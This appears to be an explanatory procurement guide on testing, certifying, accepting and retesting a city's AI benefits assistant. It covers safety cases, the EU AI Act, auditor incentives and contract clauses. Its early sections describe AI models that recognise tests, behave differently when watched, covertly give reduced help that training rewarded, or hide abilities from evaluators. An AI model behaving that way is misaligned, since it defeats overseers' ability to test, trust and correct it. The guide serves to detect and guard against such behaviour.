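West Virginia University's engineers caught Volkswagen by measuring cars on the road, and the city can do something similar. For a month, the assistant could draft replies to real enquiries while caseworkers sent residents their own. The caseworkers would then mark a random sample of the drafts. The supplier wouldn't know which drafts were in the sample, and the assistant's input would contain neither that information nor invented residents that could reveal the test. This would expose B quickly but not a system that misbehaved only in rare circumstances, so the city would also need to monitor the assistant after delivery.

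Replaying old conversations takes fewer resources but is less convincing. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has its models continue them from the same point. For tasks that require tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial, so, as with ordinary tests, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

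Training records can show whether a developer rewarded the wrong behaviour. Astra's gap between safety and capability tasks grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. In some tests, one of the scoring systems gave covertly reduced help a higher score than either an open refusal or a complete answer. OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the problem, but the records gave investigators a possible cause to examine, which the finished model's answers didn't.

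Testers who can examine a model's internal activity may also be able to distinguish hypotheses that fit the same behaviour, because A and B may reach the same answer by different computations. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside testers need this access because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Testers can also try to suppress this recognition inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Santos-Grueiro supports using internal evidence but doesn't claim that current tools can give strong guarantees.

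### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea for advanced AI from industries that already use it. The developer defines the system and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes and justifies any assumptions about the setting. The developer then argues that the parts of the system are unlikely to cause those outcomes, either individually or together.

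Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument, which the city could use as follows:

- Inability: the assistant can't reveal residents' records because it has no access to them.
- Control: the assistant could give bad advice about an appeal, but a caseworker checks every such reply before the resident sees it.
- Trustworthiness: the assistant could give bad advice about housing support, but the evidence shows that it rarely does.
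- Deference: other AI systems, which are at least as reliable as human experts, judge the assistant to be safe.

Evaluation awareness weakens the trustworthiness argument most. Clymer and colleagues wrote that showing a capable system isn't waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would probably require fundamental research advances. A control argument avoids much of this problem because it assumes the system is already trying to cause harm. But it still depends on knowing what the system can do, so it could fail if the system hid its abilities during testing. The inability argument about records is the easiest for the city to check, because its own staff can confirm what the assistant can access.

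Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment in its own models is very unlikely. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of the training Anthropic actually used, and an assessment of the finished models. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that Anthropic plans to keep several lines of argument so that it doesn't depend only on realistic tests. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

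Combining several kinds of evidence helps much less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that three kinds of evidence would each miss a bad system 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But suppose half of each one's misses come from a single cause that misleads all three, such as the system recognising that researchers are studying it. All three would then miss it about 10% of the time, nearly 13 times as often. A safety case could easily contain the mistake of treating related evidence as independent. For example, experience with earlier systems is not independent of the latest tests if much of it came from similar tests.

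Clymer and colleagues suggest that evaluators read the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. They cite the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod aircraft, which criticised safety cases for drawing attention away from possible failures. A city probably can't afford a full risk case, but it could pay an outside expert for a few days to look for one mistake that would undermine several parts of the supplier's argument.

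### Clauses a buyer can enforce

A promise that the assistant "is aligned" is nearly worthless to the city. A and B would both appear to meet it at delivery. If B later gave bad advice, the supplier could reply that B had the right goals but made mistakes, and the contract would provide no way to decide whether that was true.

It would be better to require the assistant to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, since the city could then compare failure rates in test and real conversations. With about 450 of each, the city would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. It would need about 23,500 of each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

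A duty to disclose evidence is easier to enforce:

> (a) Before acceptance, the supplier shall give the city every result it holds, or can obtain from the model's developer, on whether the model recognises tests, behaves differently in tests than in use, or does worse work without telling the user. The supplier shall state the method and the rate for each result. (b) The supplier shall report any new such result within ten working days of learning of it. (c) The supplier may withhold trade secrets, but it may not withhold a result because it is unfavourable. It shall explain how any omission affects the conclusions. (d) The supplier shall not mark the city's test conversations or treat them differently from residents' conversations. (e) A failed test counts even if the assistant recognised it as a test.

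The city could enforce these terms without proving anything about the assistant's goals. It would only have to show, for example, that the supplier withheld a report or that its software treated test accounts differently. The EPA's case against Volkswagen relied partly on a similar duty. US rules required carmakers to disclose any device that could reduce the effect of emissions controls, and Volkswagen had left its software out of its certification applications.

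Part (c) resembles the terms on which Apollo Research is assessing OpenAI's models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions.

Disclosure doesn't make an assistant safer, and a supplier that never looks for these problems will have nothing to disclose. The contract should therefore also require the supplier to take specific measurements, such as the comparison of 450 test conversations with 450 real ones, and to report the results even if it finds no difference. A small company that builds its assistant on another developer's model may be unable to examine the model's internal activity, but it can make that comparison and pass on whatever the developer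 has published.

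## Choosing who certifies and what the certificate covers

Even with a duty to disclose test results, the city must still decide whose results to believe. The supplier can test the assistant and declare that it complies, or the city or an independent assessor can test it. The city must also read the certificate carefully, because some certificates cover a supplier's office procedures and not the assistant.

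### Supplier, city or independent assessor

| | Supplier's declaration | Testing by the city | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything the supplier has, but perhaps not the underlying model | The public website, plus whatever the contract grants | Whatever the supplier or the contract grants |
| Competence | Knows the software but may not know the city's rules | Knows the rules but may lack statisticians | Knows how to test but may need caseworkers to judge answers |
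| Cost | Lowest, if the supplier tests its product anyway | About 1,500 staff hours to write questions and mark answers | A fee, plus much of the same work on questions and answers |
| Who pays | The supplier | The city | Usually the supplier |

The city probably pays for the assessment even if the supplier hires the assessor, because suppliers recover their costs through the price. It still matters who does the hiring, since an assessor that fails too many of the suppliers who hire it may lose them to a more lenient competitor. A supplier can also hire several assessors and show the city only the best result. If three assessors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad assistant, and their mistakes are independent, the supplier has a 49% chance of getting a certificate for it.

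A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Duflo and colleagues in 2013, provides good evidence that these incentives matter. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

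The city could copy most of this by choosing the assessor itself, paying a fixed fee whatever the result, and rechecking a few transcripts. It should also make the supplier disclose every assessment of the assistant, including abandoned ones. The assessor could draw the sample and run the test while the city's caseworkers judge the answers, so that each does work they are qualified for.

### Products, processes and management systems

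A product certificate means a particular product met stated requirements. For an AI system, the product is one version in one configuration. A process certificate, like the kind used for aviation software, covers how the developer designed and built the product, for example whether engineers reviewed each change.

A management-system certificate covers the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, was published in 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate for any product. Suppose the supplier found that its assistant gave seriously wrong advice in 1 in 50 conversations, recorded the risk, and had a manager accept it until a review in the spring. The supplier might well keep its certificate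 while residents got 20,000 seriously wrong answers a year.

The certificate is still useful, because a supplier that has one is more likely to know which version it is running and to have someone who handles complaints. But the city should check the certificate's scope, which may cover only one office or one line of business. Certifiers usually issue such certificates for three years and visit at least once a year, and a supplier could replace its model several times between visits.

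### The EU's procedure for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026. The Act requires a conformity assessment before a "high-risk" system goes on the market or into service. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk. It can be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment. Or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, education or employment.

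That list also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits, so an assistant that decided claims would be high-risk. An assistant that only explained the rules might not be. If an assistant told residents whether they qualified, a city in the EU would need legal advice on whether it was high-risk.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A city that commissioned an assistant and ran it under the city's own name could therefore become the provider. It would then have to do the following itself:

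1. Make the system meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. Compile a technical file that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities enough information to check it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
3. Assess the system through "internal control", or have a notified body assess it. A notified body is an assessor, often a private company, that a member state has designated for this work.
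4. Sign a declaration that the system conforms to EU law.
5. Apply the CE marking, the familiar sign on toys and appliances by which a maker indicates that a product meets EU requirements.

The Act's internal control procedure, in SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines the technical file to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with the file. None of these steps requires a new test of the finished system. The file must include signed and dated test reports, but no outsider has to read them before the system goes on sale.

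A notified body also reviews the quality management system and the technical file, but it has more power to verify their contents. The Act gives it access to the training and test data it needs, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

Most providers will never meet a notified body. The table combines the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the changes that the European Union made in July 2026:

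| High-risk system | Who assesses it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider may do so if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must |
| The other seven categories in Annex III, including education, employment and public benefits | The provider |
| AI in medical devices, toys and some other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |
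| AI in vehicles, aircraft and, since the 2026 changes, machinery | Nobody, because other laws cover these products |

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. The Commission can adopt common specifications as a substitute. For biometrics, applying either in full also lets the provider skip assessment by a notified body. Some product laws give manufacturers a similar option, but if the product contains high-risk AI, they can use it only if they also follow standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for AI.

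The presumption helps a supplier in a dispute with a regulator but helps the city much less. A standard could explain how to choose and document an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting that level at 1 failure in 1,000.

### Postponed duties and late standards

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. It cited late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

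*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes an earlier plan under which the duties for Annex III systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. The final law has fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing. The European standards bodies put a draft on quality management systems out for public comment in October 2025, but the July 2026 regulation still described the standards as delayed.

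If the standards aren't ready in time, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body unless the Commission adopts common specifications. Providers in the other seven categories will still assess themselves, but against the Act's general wording.

Notified bodies may also be scarce at first, so the European Union is letting those that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products too, if they have passed certain checks. These bodies have until January 28, 2028, to apply for designation under the AI Act. Designations will use codes for kinds of product and kinds of AI technology. A buyer should check that an assessor's codes cover the system it is buying, since an expert on lifts may know little about language models.

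Cost will probably limit how much testing anyone does. According to Niestadt, the Commission first estimated that the Act would cost companies at most €10,000, and later acknowledged that several of its estimates could be too low. The city needs 1,500 hours to write and mark its own test, which would cost €60,000 at €40 an hour.

Until the new dates, an EU buyer can't assume that a high-risk system has been through the procedure. Even after that, a supplier generally doesn't need a new assessment to keep selling a type of system that was already lawfully on the market, unless its design changes significantly. The buyer can still ask in the contract for the technical file and the declaration.

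### The PIP breast implants

An outside assessor can visit a factory for years without noticing that the product is wrong. Around 2000 the French company PIP began filling some of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes how PIP chose these implants at random, kept its purchases of industrial gel off its books and falsified invoices for medical gel.

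PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. It carried out eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance, and approved PIP each time. It never physically inspected the implants or audited PIP's business records. By the time French investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

In its own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland maintains that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. It adds that PIP systematically hid the evidence and that French criminal courts found TÜV Rheinland to be a victim of the fraud.

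Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the maker's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law governs when patients can claim damages from them.

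French judges disagreed about whether there had been such a sign. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) noted that it had found no fault by TÜV Rheinland in 2015, and that its February 2021 ruling was the first by an appeal court to hold the company liable. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges thought the company should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. Since PIP falsified its invoices, an auditor might have had to ask the gel supplier for its own sales figures.

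In May 2023 France's top court quashed several appeal rulings in part or in full and sent those cases to Lyon. But it also confirmed the certifier's liability, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts.

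A small test of the product would probably have exposed the fraud. If 1 in 10 implants contained industrial gel, chemical tests on 29 bought at random from clinics would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. If half did, five implants would have been enough. Because PIP mixed good and bad implants, testing a single one could easily have missed the problem.

An AI supplier could make a similar substitution by having an expensive model certified and then sending most residents' questions to a cheaper one. A review of its written procedures wouldn't reveal this. The city could, without warning, send the same test questions to the certified system and the live service and compare how often each fails. It could also ask the certified model's developer how much use it had billed the supplier for, and compare that with the number of conversations.

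### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum.

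*Null Compliance* (2024) looked for these audits at 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of 511 that consisted mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. The study found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The list included employers whose audits the researchers had found in an earlier search, so the rate among other employers may have been lower.

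This doesn't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might think the law didn't apply, or might have hidden a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance".

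Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors in a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below that mark. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One possible reason, according to *Null Compliance*, is that a bad audit could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which might cost far more than the fine for not publishing.

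The New York State Comptroller later found that the city had not enforced the law well, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The review covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

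### The case for and against self-certification

Critics object that under the EU's AI Act, providers will largely certify themselves. Providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight Annex III categories, and where they need a notified body, they can usually choose which one. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, note that scholars have criticised this reliance on private assessors under contract to the companies they assess. They also question whether procedures written for other products suit AI. As in New York, providers can sometimes exempt themselves, for example by concluding that a listed system performs only a narrow procedural task.

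The main reply is that documentation creates duties and leaves evidence. Suppose a charity discovers that an assistant gives wrong advice in 1 in 50 housing cases. An investigator with the technical file can see whether the provider tested housing questions, what it found and who signed the report, rather than starting from nothing. If the provider never tested them, it may have broken its duty to manage foreseeable risks. If it reported 1 failure in 2,000, the investigator can repeat the test. The provider must keep the file and the declaration for ten years, so it can't easily invent a better explanation later.

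The EU also handles exemptions better than New York does. The Commission had proposed ending the requirement that providers who exempt themselves register their systems in an EU database. The final law keeps a simpler form of registration and lets authorities demand the provider's reasons. Outsiders can therefore count the providers that claimed this exemption, though not those that decided their systems weren't on the list.

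But a file deters nobody if no one is likely to read it. The maximum fine in New York is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. An employer with a 1% chance of paying that in full would expect to lose only about $5,500 a year. Self-certification is therefore much more useful to a buyer who reads the file than to one who relies on a regulator to read it. The city could pay an expert to read the file before acceptance, and make the declaration a term of the contract so that a false statement would be a breach.

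### Questions to ask about a certificate

- Which exact release of the model did the assessor examine?
- What was the configuration, including instructions, source documents, filters and connected tools?
- For what use? The 18 New York employers had published only 13 different audits, because some posted the same report as their software vendor. A certificate based on other customers' data may not apply to the city's residents.
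- Which tests did the assessor run itself? It should give the number of trials, how it chose them, the pass mark and the number of failures. If it only read the supplier's reports, the certificate should make that clear.
- What access did it have? An assessor may have used the public website, the internal logs or the model itself. The city should also ask what the assessor requested and didn't get.
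- Who chose and paid the assessor, and did any other assessor examine the system first?
- When does the certificate expire, and what would end it sooner? Under the EU's Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for an Annex III system, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The city should require the supplier to report any suspension within a day.

A certificate that answered these questions might read:

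> Between March 2 and March 20, the assessor tested release 4.2 of the assistant, with the instructions, documents and filters in Annex A, on questions in English and Spanish about the city's benefits. It drew 4,742 questions at random from recent enquiries and put them to the live service without notifying the supplier. The city's caseworkers judged every answer and found one seriously wrong, which was the most the plan allowed. The assessor had access to the service's logs but not to the model's internal files. The city chose the assessor and paid a fixed fee. The supplier has disclosed no other assessment. This certificate ends after 12 months, or earlier if the supplier changes anything in Annex A.

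## Accepting delivery and retesting after updates

A certificate describes the assistant that an assessor examined, perhaps months ago and on another computer. Before paying, the city must check that the supplier has delivered the same assistant and that it works on the city's own website. The city must then decide what to do each time something changes.

### Six steps to acceptance

The city could accept the assistant in this order:

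1. Freeze the version and settings. The parties sign Annex A, the list of the assistant's components and settings, including any connected tools. If the supplier changes any of them before the test ends, the test starts again.
2. Test the assistant as installed. Testers reach it through the city's website, as residents will.
3. Use cases that the supplier hasn't seen. The city draws 4,742 questions at random from recent enquiries, and caseworkers write down what each resident was entitled to before they read the assistant's answers.
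4. Apply the agreed rule. The assistant passes if caseworkers find no more than one seriously wrong conversation.
5. Record every exception, such as a conversation that testers had to replace.
6. Release the assistant in stages, with fewer checks at each stage.

Testing the installed system can reveal faults that a supplier's demonstration wouldn't. For example, the city's website might cut off long answers, or its security software might remove the link to an appeal form. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends doing this testing during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection doesn't show how the real service behaves.

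The European Commission's template for public buyers obliges the supplier to test in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. But it defines "delivery" as the time when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all the agreed conditions and is ready for use. A city that paid on delivery would be relying on the supplier's statement, so its contract should make payment depend on the system passing the city's test.

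The contract needs rules for exceptions because people tend to look for excuses only when a system fails. Suppose that during the test the assistant gives one resident the wrong appeal deadline, the website crashes during a second conversation, and two caseworkers disagree about whether a third resident would lose $100. The contract could say that testers replace any crashed conversation with the next question on a reserve list, and that a third caseworker, who doesn't know the score, settles disagreements. If that caseworker puts the loss at $85, the assistant has one failure and passes. The city should still record all three problems, because frequent crashes would also make the system a bad purchase.

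If the parties instead argued about each failure after seeing the score, and always agreed to excuse two, an assistant whose failure rate is at the city's limit of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 30% chance of passing rather than 5%.

### Repeating a failed test

A supplier whose assistant fails will want to try again. Even if each attempt uses new questions, an assistant that stays at the limit has about a 10% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, 40% in ten and 64% in twenty.

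Extending a test after a failure has a similar effect. Suppose the city plans a test of 2,995 conversations with no failures allowed and finds one failure. The supplier offers to continue to 4,742 conversations, because a test of that length allows one failure. Either plan alone gives an assistant at the limit a 5% chance of passing, but switching plans after the first failure raises that chance to 7.6%.

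Reusing the questions is even worse. An assistant with a failure rate at the limit would fail about five of 4,742 questions. If the supplier saw these failures and corrected only those answers, the assistant would pass the same test, but residents would get wrong advice almost as often as before.

Banning retests altogether would be harsh, because about 8% of assistants that fail in only 1 in 10,000 conversations would also fail the test. The city can allow one retest by dividing its 5% risk between two longer tests:

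> The supplier may take the acceptance test once and, after a documented repair, once more with new questions. The first test shall have 5,011 conversations and the second 6,636. The assistant passes either test if at most one conversation contains seriously wrong advice. A new version does not entitle the supplier to a further attempt. Neither party may extend a test after it begins.

An assistant at the limit has a 4% chance of passing the first test and a 1% chance of passing the second, so its total chance of being accepted stays just under 5%. The good assistant now has about a 1.3% chance of failing both. The first test needs 269 more conversations than before, and the city could charge the supplier for the second test.

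The clause counts attempts across the whole purchase, not for each version. Otherwise a supplier could change one sentence in the instructions, call the result a new assistant and restart the count.

### Staged release

Suppose a state lets a company's AI prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit and loosens supervision in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

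If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the state can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. An AI that was wrong in 1% of cases would have about a 37% chance of making no errors in the first 100, but less than a 1% chance of making none in all 500.

The first stage therefore provides little evidence about the error rate, but it protects patients, because the physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. In the second stage the physician finds out about a bad prescription only afterwards, which is easier to accept for acne creams than for drugs that can kill someone within a day.

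Weekly samples are a much weaker check. If the physician looked at 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of prescriptions had errors, a week's sample would contain no errors about 82% of the time. The physician would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. By then, a service that issued 1,000 prescriptions a week would have issued about 150 with errors.

These figures assume that the physician recognises every error. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the physician may be working from the same incomplete record as the AI. They also assume that the AI stays the same. If the company replaced its model after the 300th patient, only the last 200 cases would be direct evidence about the new one, and the upper limit would rise from 0.6% to about 1.5%.

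The city can copy the stages but needs larger numbers, because 500 conversations without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about six times its limit. For the first 500 conversations, a caseworker could approve each reply before the resident sees it. Caseworkers could then read each of the next 5,000 conversations within two working days, in time to correct most wrong advice before a deadline passes. At full volume the assistant would reach 5,000 conversations in under two days, so the city would have to restrict access, perhaps to one district. At 1,000 conversations a week, reading them would take about four caseworkers five weeks.

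The contract should also state the conditions for moving the assistant from one stage to the next. The city could end the second stage if caseworkers found no more than one seriously wrong conversation in the 5,000. If they found more, the city could return to approving every reply until the supplier fixed the fault.

### What a change does to a test result

A test result describes one version of the assistant, in one configuration, with one population of users. The supplier can change the first two, and the third can change by itself:

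| Change | How it could cause failures | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Any answer could change | Full |
| New standing instructions | A limit of 100 words could make the assistant leave out deadlines | Usually full |
| New document about one benefit | Answers about that benefit could be wrong, or contradict another document | That benefit, plus a small sample of other questions |
| New tool, such as access to case records | The assistant could reveal records that it couldn't see before | Full, plus tests for the new harms |
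| New users, such as people in a second city | They could ask about situations that the test rarely included | Questions from the new users |

The last row is easy to overlook because nobody has changed the assistant. Suppose a factory closes and 5% of conversations now come from people who have never claimed before. If the assistant is seriously wrong in 1 in 50 of those conversations, those errors alone will reach the city's limit of 1 in 1,000.

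A partial retest is safe only if somebody can show which answers the change can affect. An assistant that looks up documents can record which ones it used, so the supplier could show that the assistant used the housing document in 4% of last month's conversations. The city could then concentrate the retest on those. Nobody can show which answers a new model would change, because engineers can't trace which answers depend on which parts of the network. A new model with a better average score still needs a retest, since it could be worse at appeals.

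If the change affects only questions about eligibility, for which the city's limit is 1 failure in 500, the city can use a zero-failure plan with 1,497 conversations, less than a third of a full test. The small sample of other questions checks the claim that nothing else has changed, and a failure there should trigger a full retest.

If the city has access to the old and new versions at the same time, it can run another kind of partial test by putting the same questions to both and having caseworkers read only the answers that differ in substance. If 200 of 5,011 answers differed, the reading would take about 33 hours instead of 835. The test is good for finding new faults, but it can't show that a new model meets the limit if the supplier has already seen the questions and could have trained on them.

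Frequent updates make full testing impractical. With a new model every month, caseworkers would spend about 10,000 hours a year marking transcripts. Even if every version failed in only 1 in 10,000 conversations, there would be about a 68% chance that at least one version failed its first test during the year. The city should therefore ask for two or three planned releases a year and handle changes to benefit rules separately with partial retests.

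### The US government's clause

In March 2026, GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, published a draft contract clause that covered testing and updates but set no failure rate. The clause let the government run its own benchmarks at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", without disclosing its questions or methods. The contractor had to provide tools for running the benchmarks automatically.

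BSA, the software companies' trade association, asked the agency to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed ones. It has a point about methods, since a supplier can't aim for a standard it has never seen. But if the questions were public, suppliers could train on them. The city can satisfy both concerns by publishing the marking rule, the number of questions and the pass mark, and keeping only the questions secret.

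The draft also required the contractor to use "reasonable effort" to provide access to a successor model for at least 30 days before replacing the old one, or 15 days if the successor was a minor version. It didn't define "major" or "minor", so a contractor could halve the period by calling the new model version 4.3 instead of 5.0.

Thirty days is enough only if the city prepares in advance. Five full-time caseworkers could mark 5,011 conversations in about 21 working days, but finishing within 15 calendar days would take about ten. Writing the questions as well, at 20 minutes each, would take another 1,700 hours. Zava similarly advises buyers to have their own tests ready before negotiating for access.

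Under the third term, the contractor had to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the system's safeguards or made its answers less truthful. The notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor had evaluated it and any harm found. In seven days, the city's assistant would have about 19,000 conversations, and if the change had raised its failure rate to 1 in 50, about 380 of them would contain seriously wrong advice. The period also begins only when the contractor identifies the problem, so a contractor can avoid having to report by not checking for problems.

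Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, report that GSA's June 2026 revision kept the undisclosed benchmarks and the seven-day notice. The law firm PilieroMazza (2026) reports that it also kept the 30 and 15 days of access. The revision added immediate notice of emergency changes, including whether the contractor could return to the earlier version.

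GSA issued the final clause on September 28, 2026, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It is a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's own regulations that applies at once, and FedScoop reports that it will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The main terms developed as follows:

| Term | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
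|---|---|---|---|
| Government benchmarks on the live system | Contractor must provide the tools | Right to test kept, with undisclosed benchmarks | Right to test kept, but contractor need only make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Access to a successor model | 30 or 15 days, with reasonable effort | Kept | Kept |
| Notice of weakened safeguards | 7 days after identifying them | Kept | Kept |
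| Notice of planned changes | 30 days for a new or changed service provider, among other changes | 30 days for any material change, including a new model | 30 days for a material change |
| Right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

### When the supplier doesn't control the model

Many suppliers build their products on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these suppliers often don't know a model has changed unless its developer publishes release notes. It wanted suppliers to report only changes they knew about or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures.

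Under the final clause, if the developer retires a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it is available.

Zava gives a recent example of how much time a model's retirement can leave for retesting. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire one release of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on November 30. If a supplier took a week to pass on the news and three weeks to rebuild the benefits assistant on the new model, the city would have 33 days left, enough for a 30-day test but not for a repair and a second test. Zava adds that OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation service, also on November 30, so a buyer that used it might have had to replace its testing tools too.

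The supplier's ignorance is a good reason to limit blame, but residents suffer the same harm whether or not the supplier knew. The city can look for unannounced changes by sending the same 200 deliberately hard questions to the live service each week. If the accepted version usually failed about 40 of them and the service failed 70 one week, something would almost certainly have changed. Results on such hard questions wouldn't show how often the service fails residents, but the city could use them to decide when to start a proper retest.

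### Substantial modification in the European template

The European Commission's contract template requires a new conformity assessment whenever the supplier "substantially modifies" the system. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the contract or alters the system's intended purpose. The supplier must also update the technical file and the instructions for use after each such change.

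This definition has several weaknesses for a buyer. The supplier must reassess the system when a change affects compliance, but it can't know whether a new model does so until somebody tests it. A supplier could also list "regular model updates" in its first assessment and argue that it had foreseen every later model. The duty covers changes made by the supplier, so it may not apply when another company changes the underlying model. A new population of users wouldn't trigger the duty either, because it isn't a change to the system.

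In the reassessment, the supplier also mainly reviews its own quality management and technical file. The US clause gives the buyer time with the new model and a right to test it. But the European template requires the system to comply from delivery until the end of the contract, so a supplier can't defend a bad update by saying the original version passed.

The city could combine the two approaches and use a clearer trigger:

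> The supplier shall give the city 45 days' notice of any change to Annex A, and access to the changed assistant on a private copy of the city's website for at least 30 of those days. The city shall decide whether to run a full or partial retest. The accepted version shall stay in service until the changed version passes. If the accepted version becomes unavailable before then, caseworkers shall approve every reply or answer residents themselves. The supplier may install an urgent security repair immediately, but caseworkers shall approve every reply until the repaired version passes.

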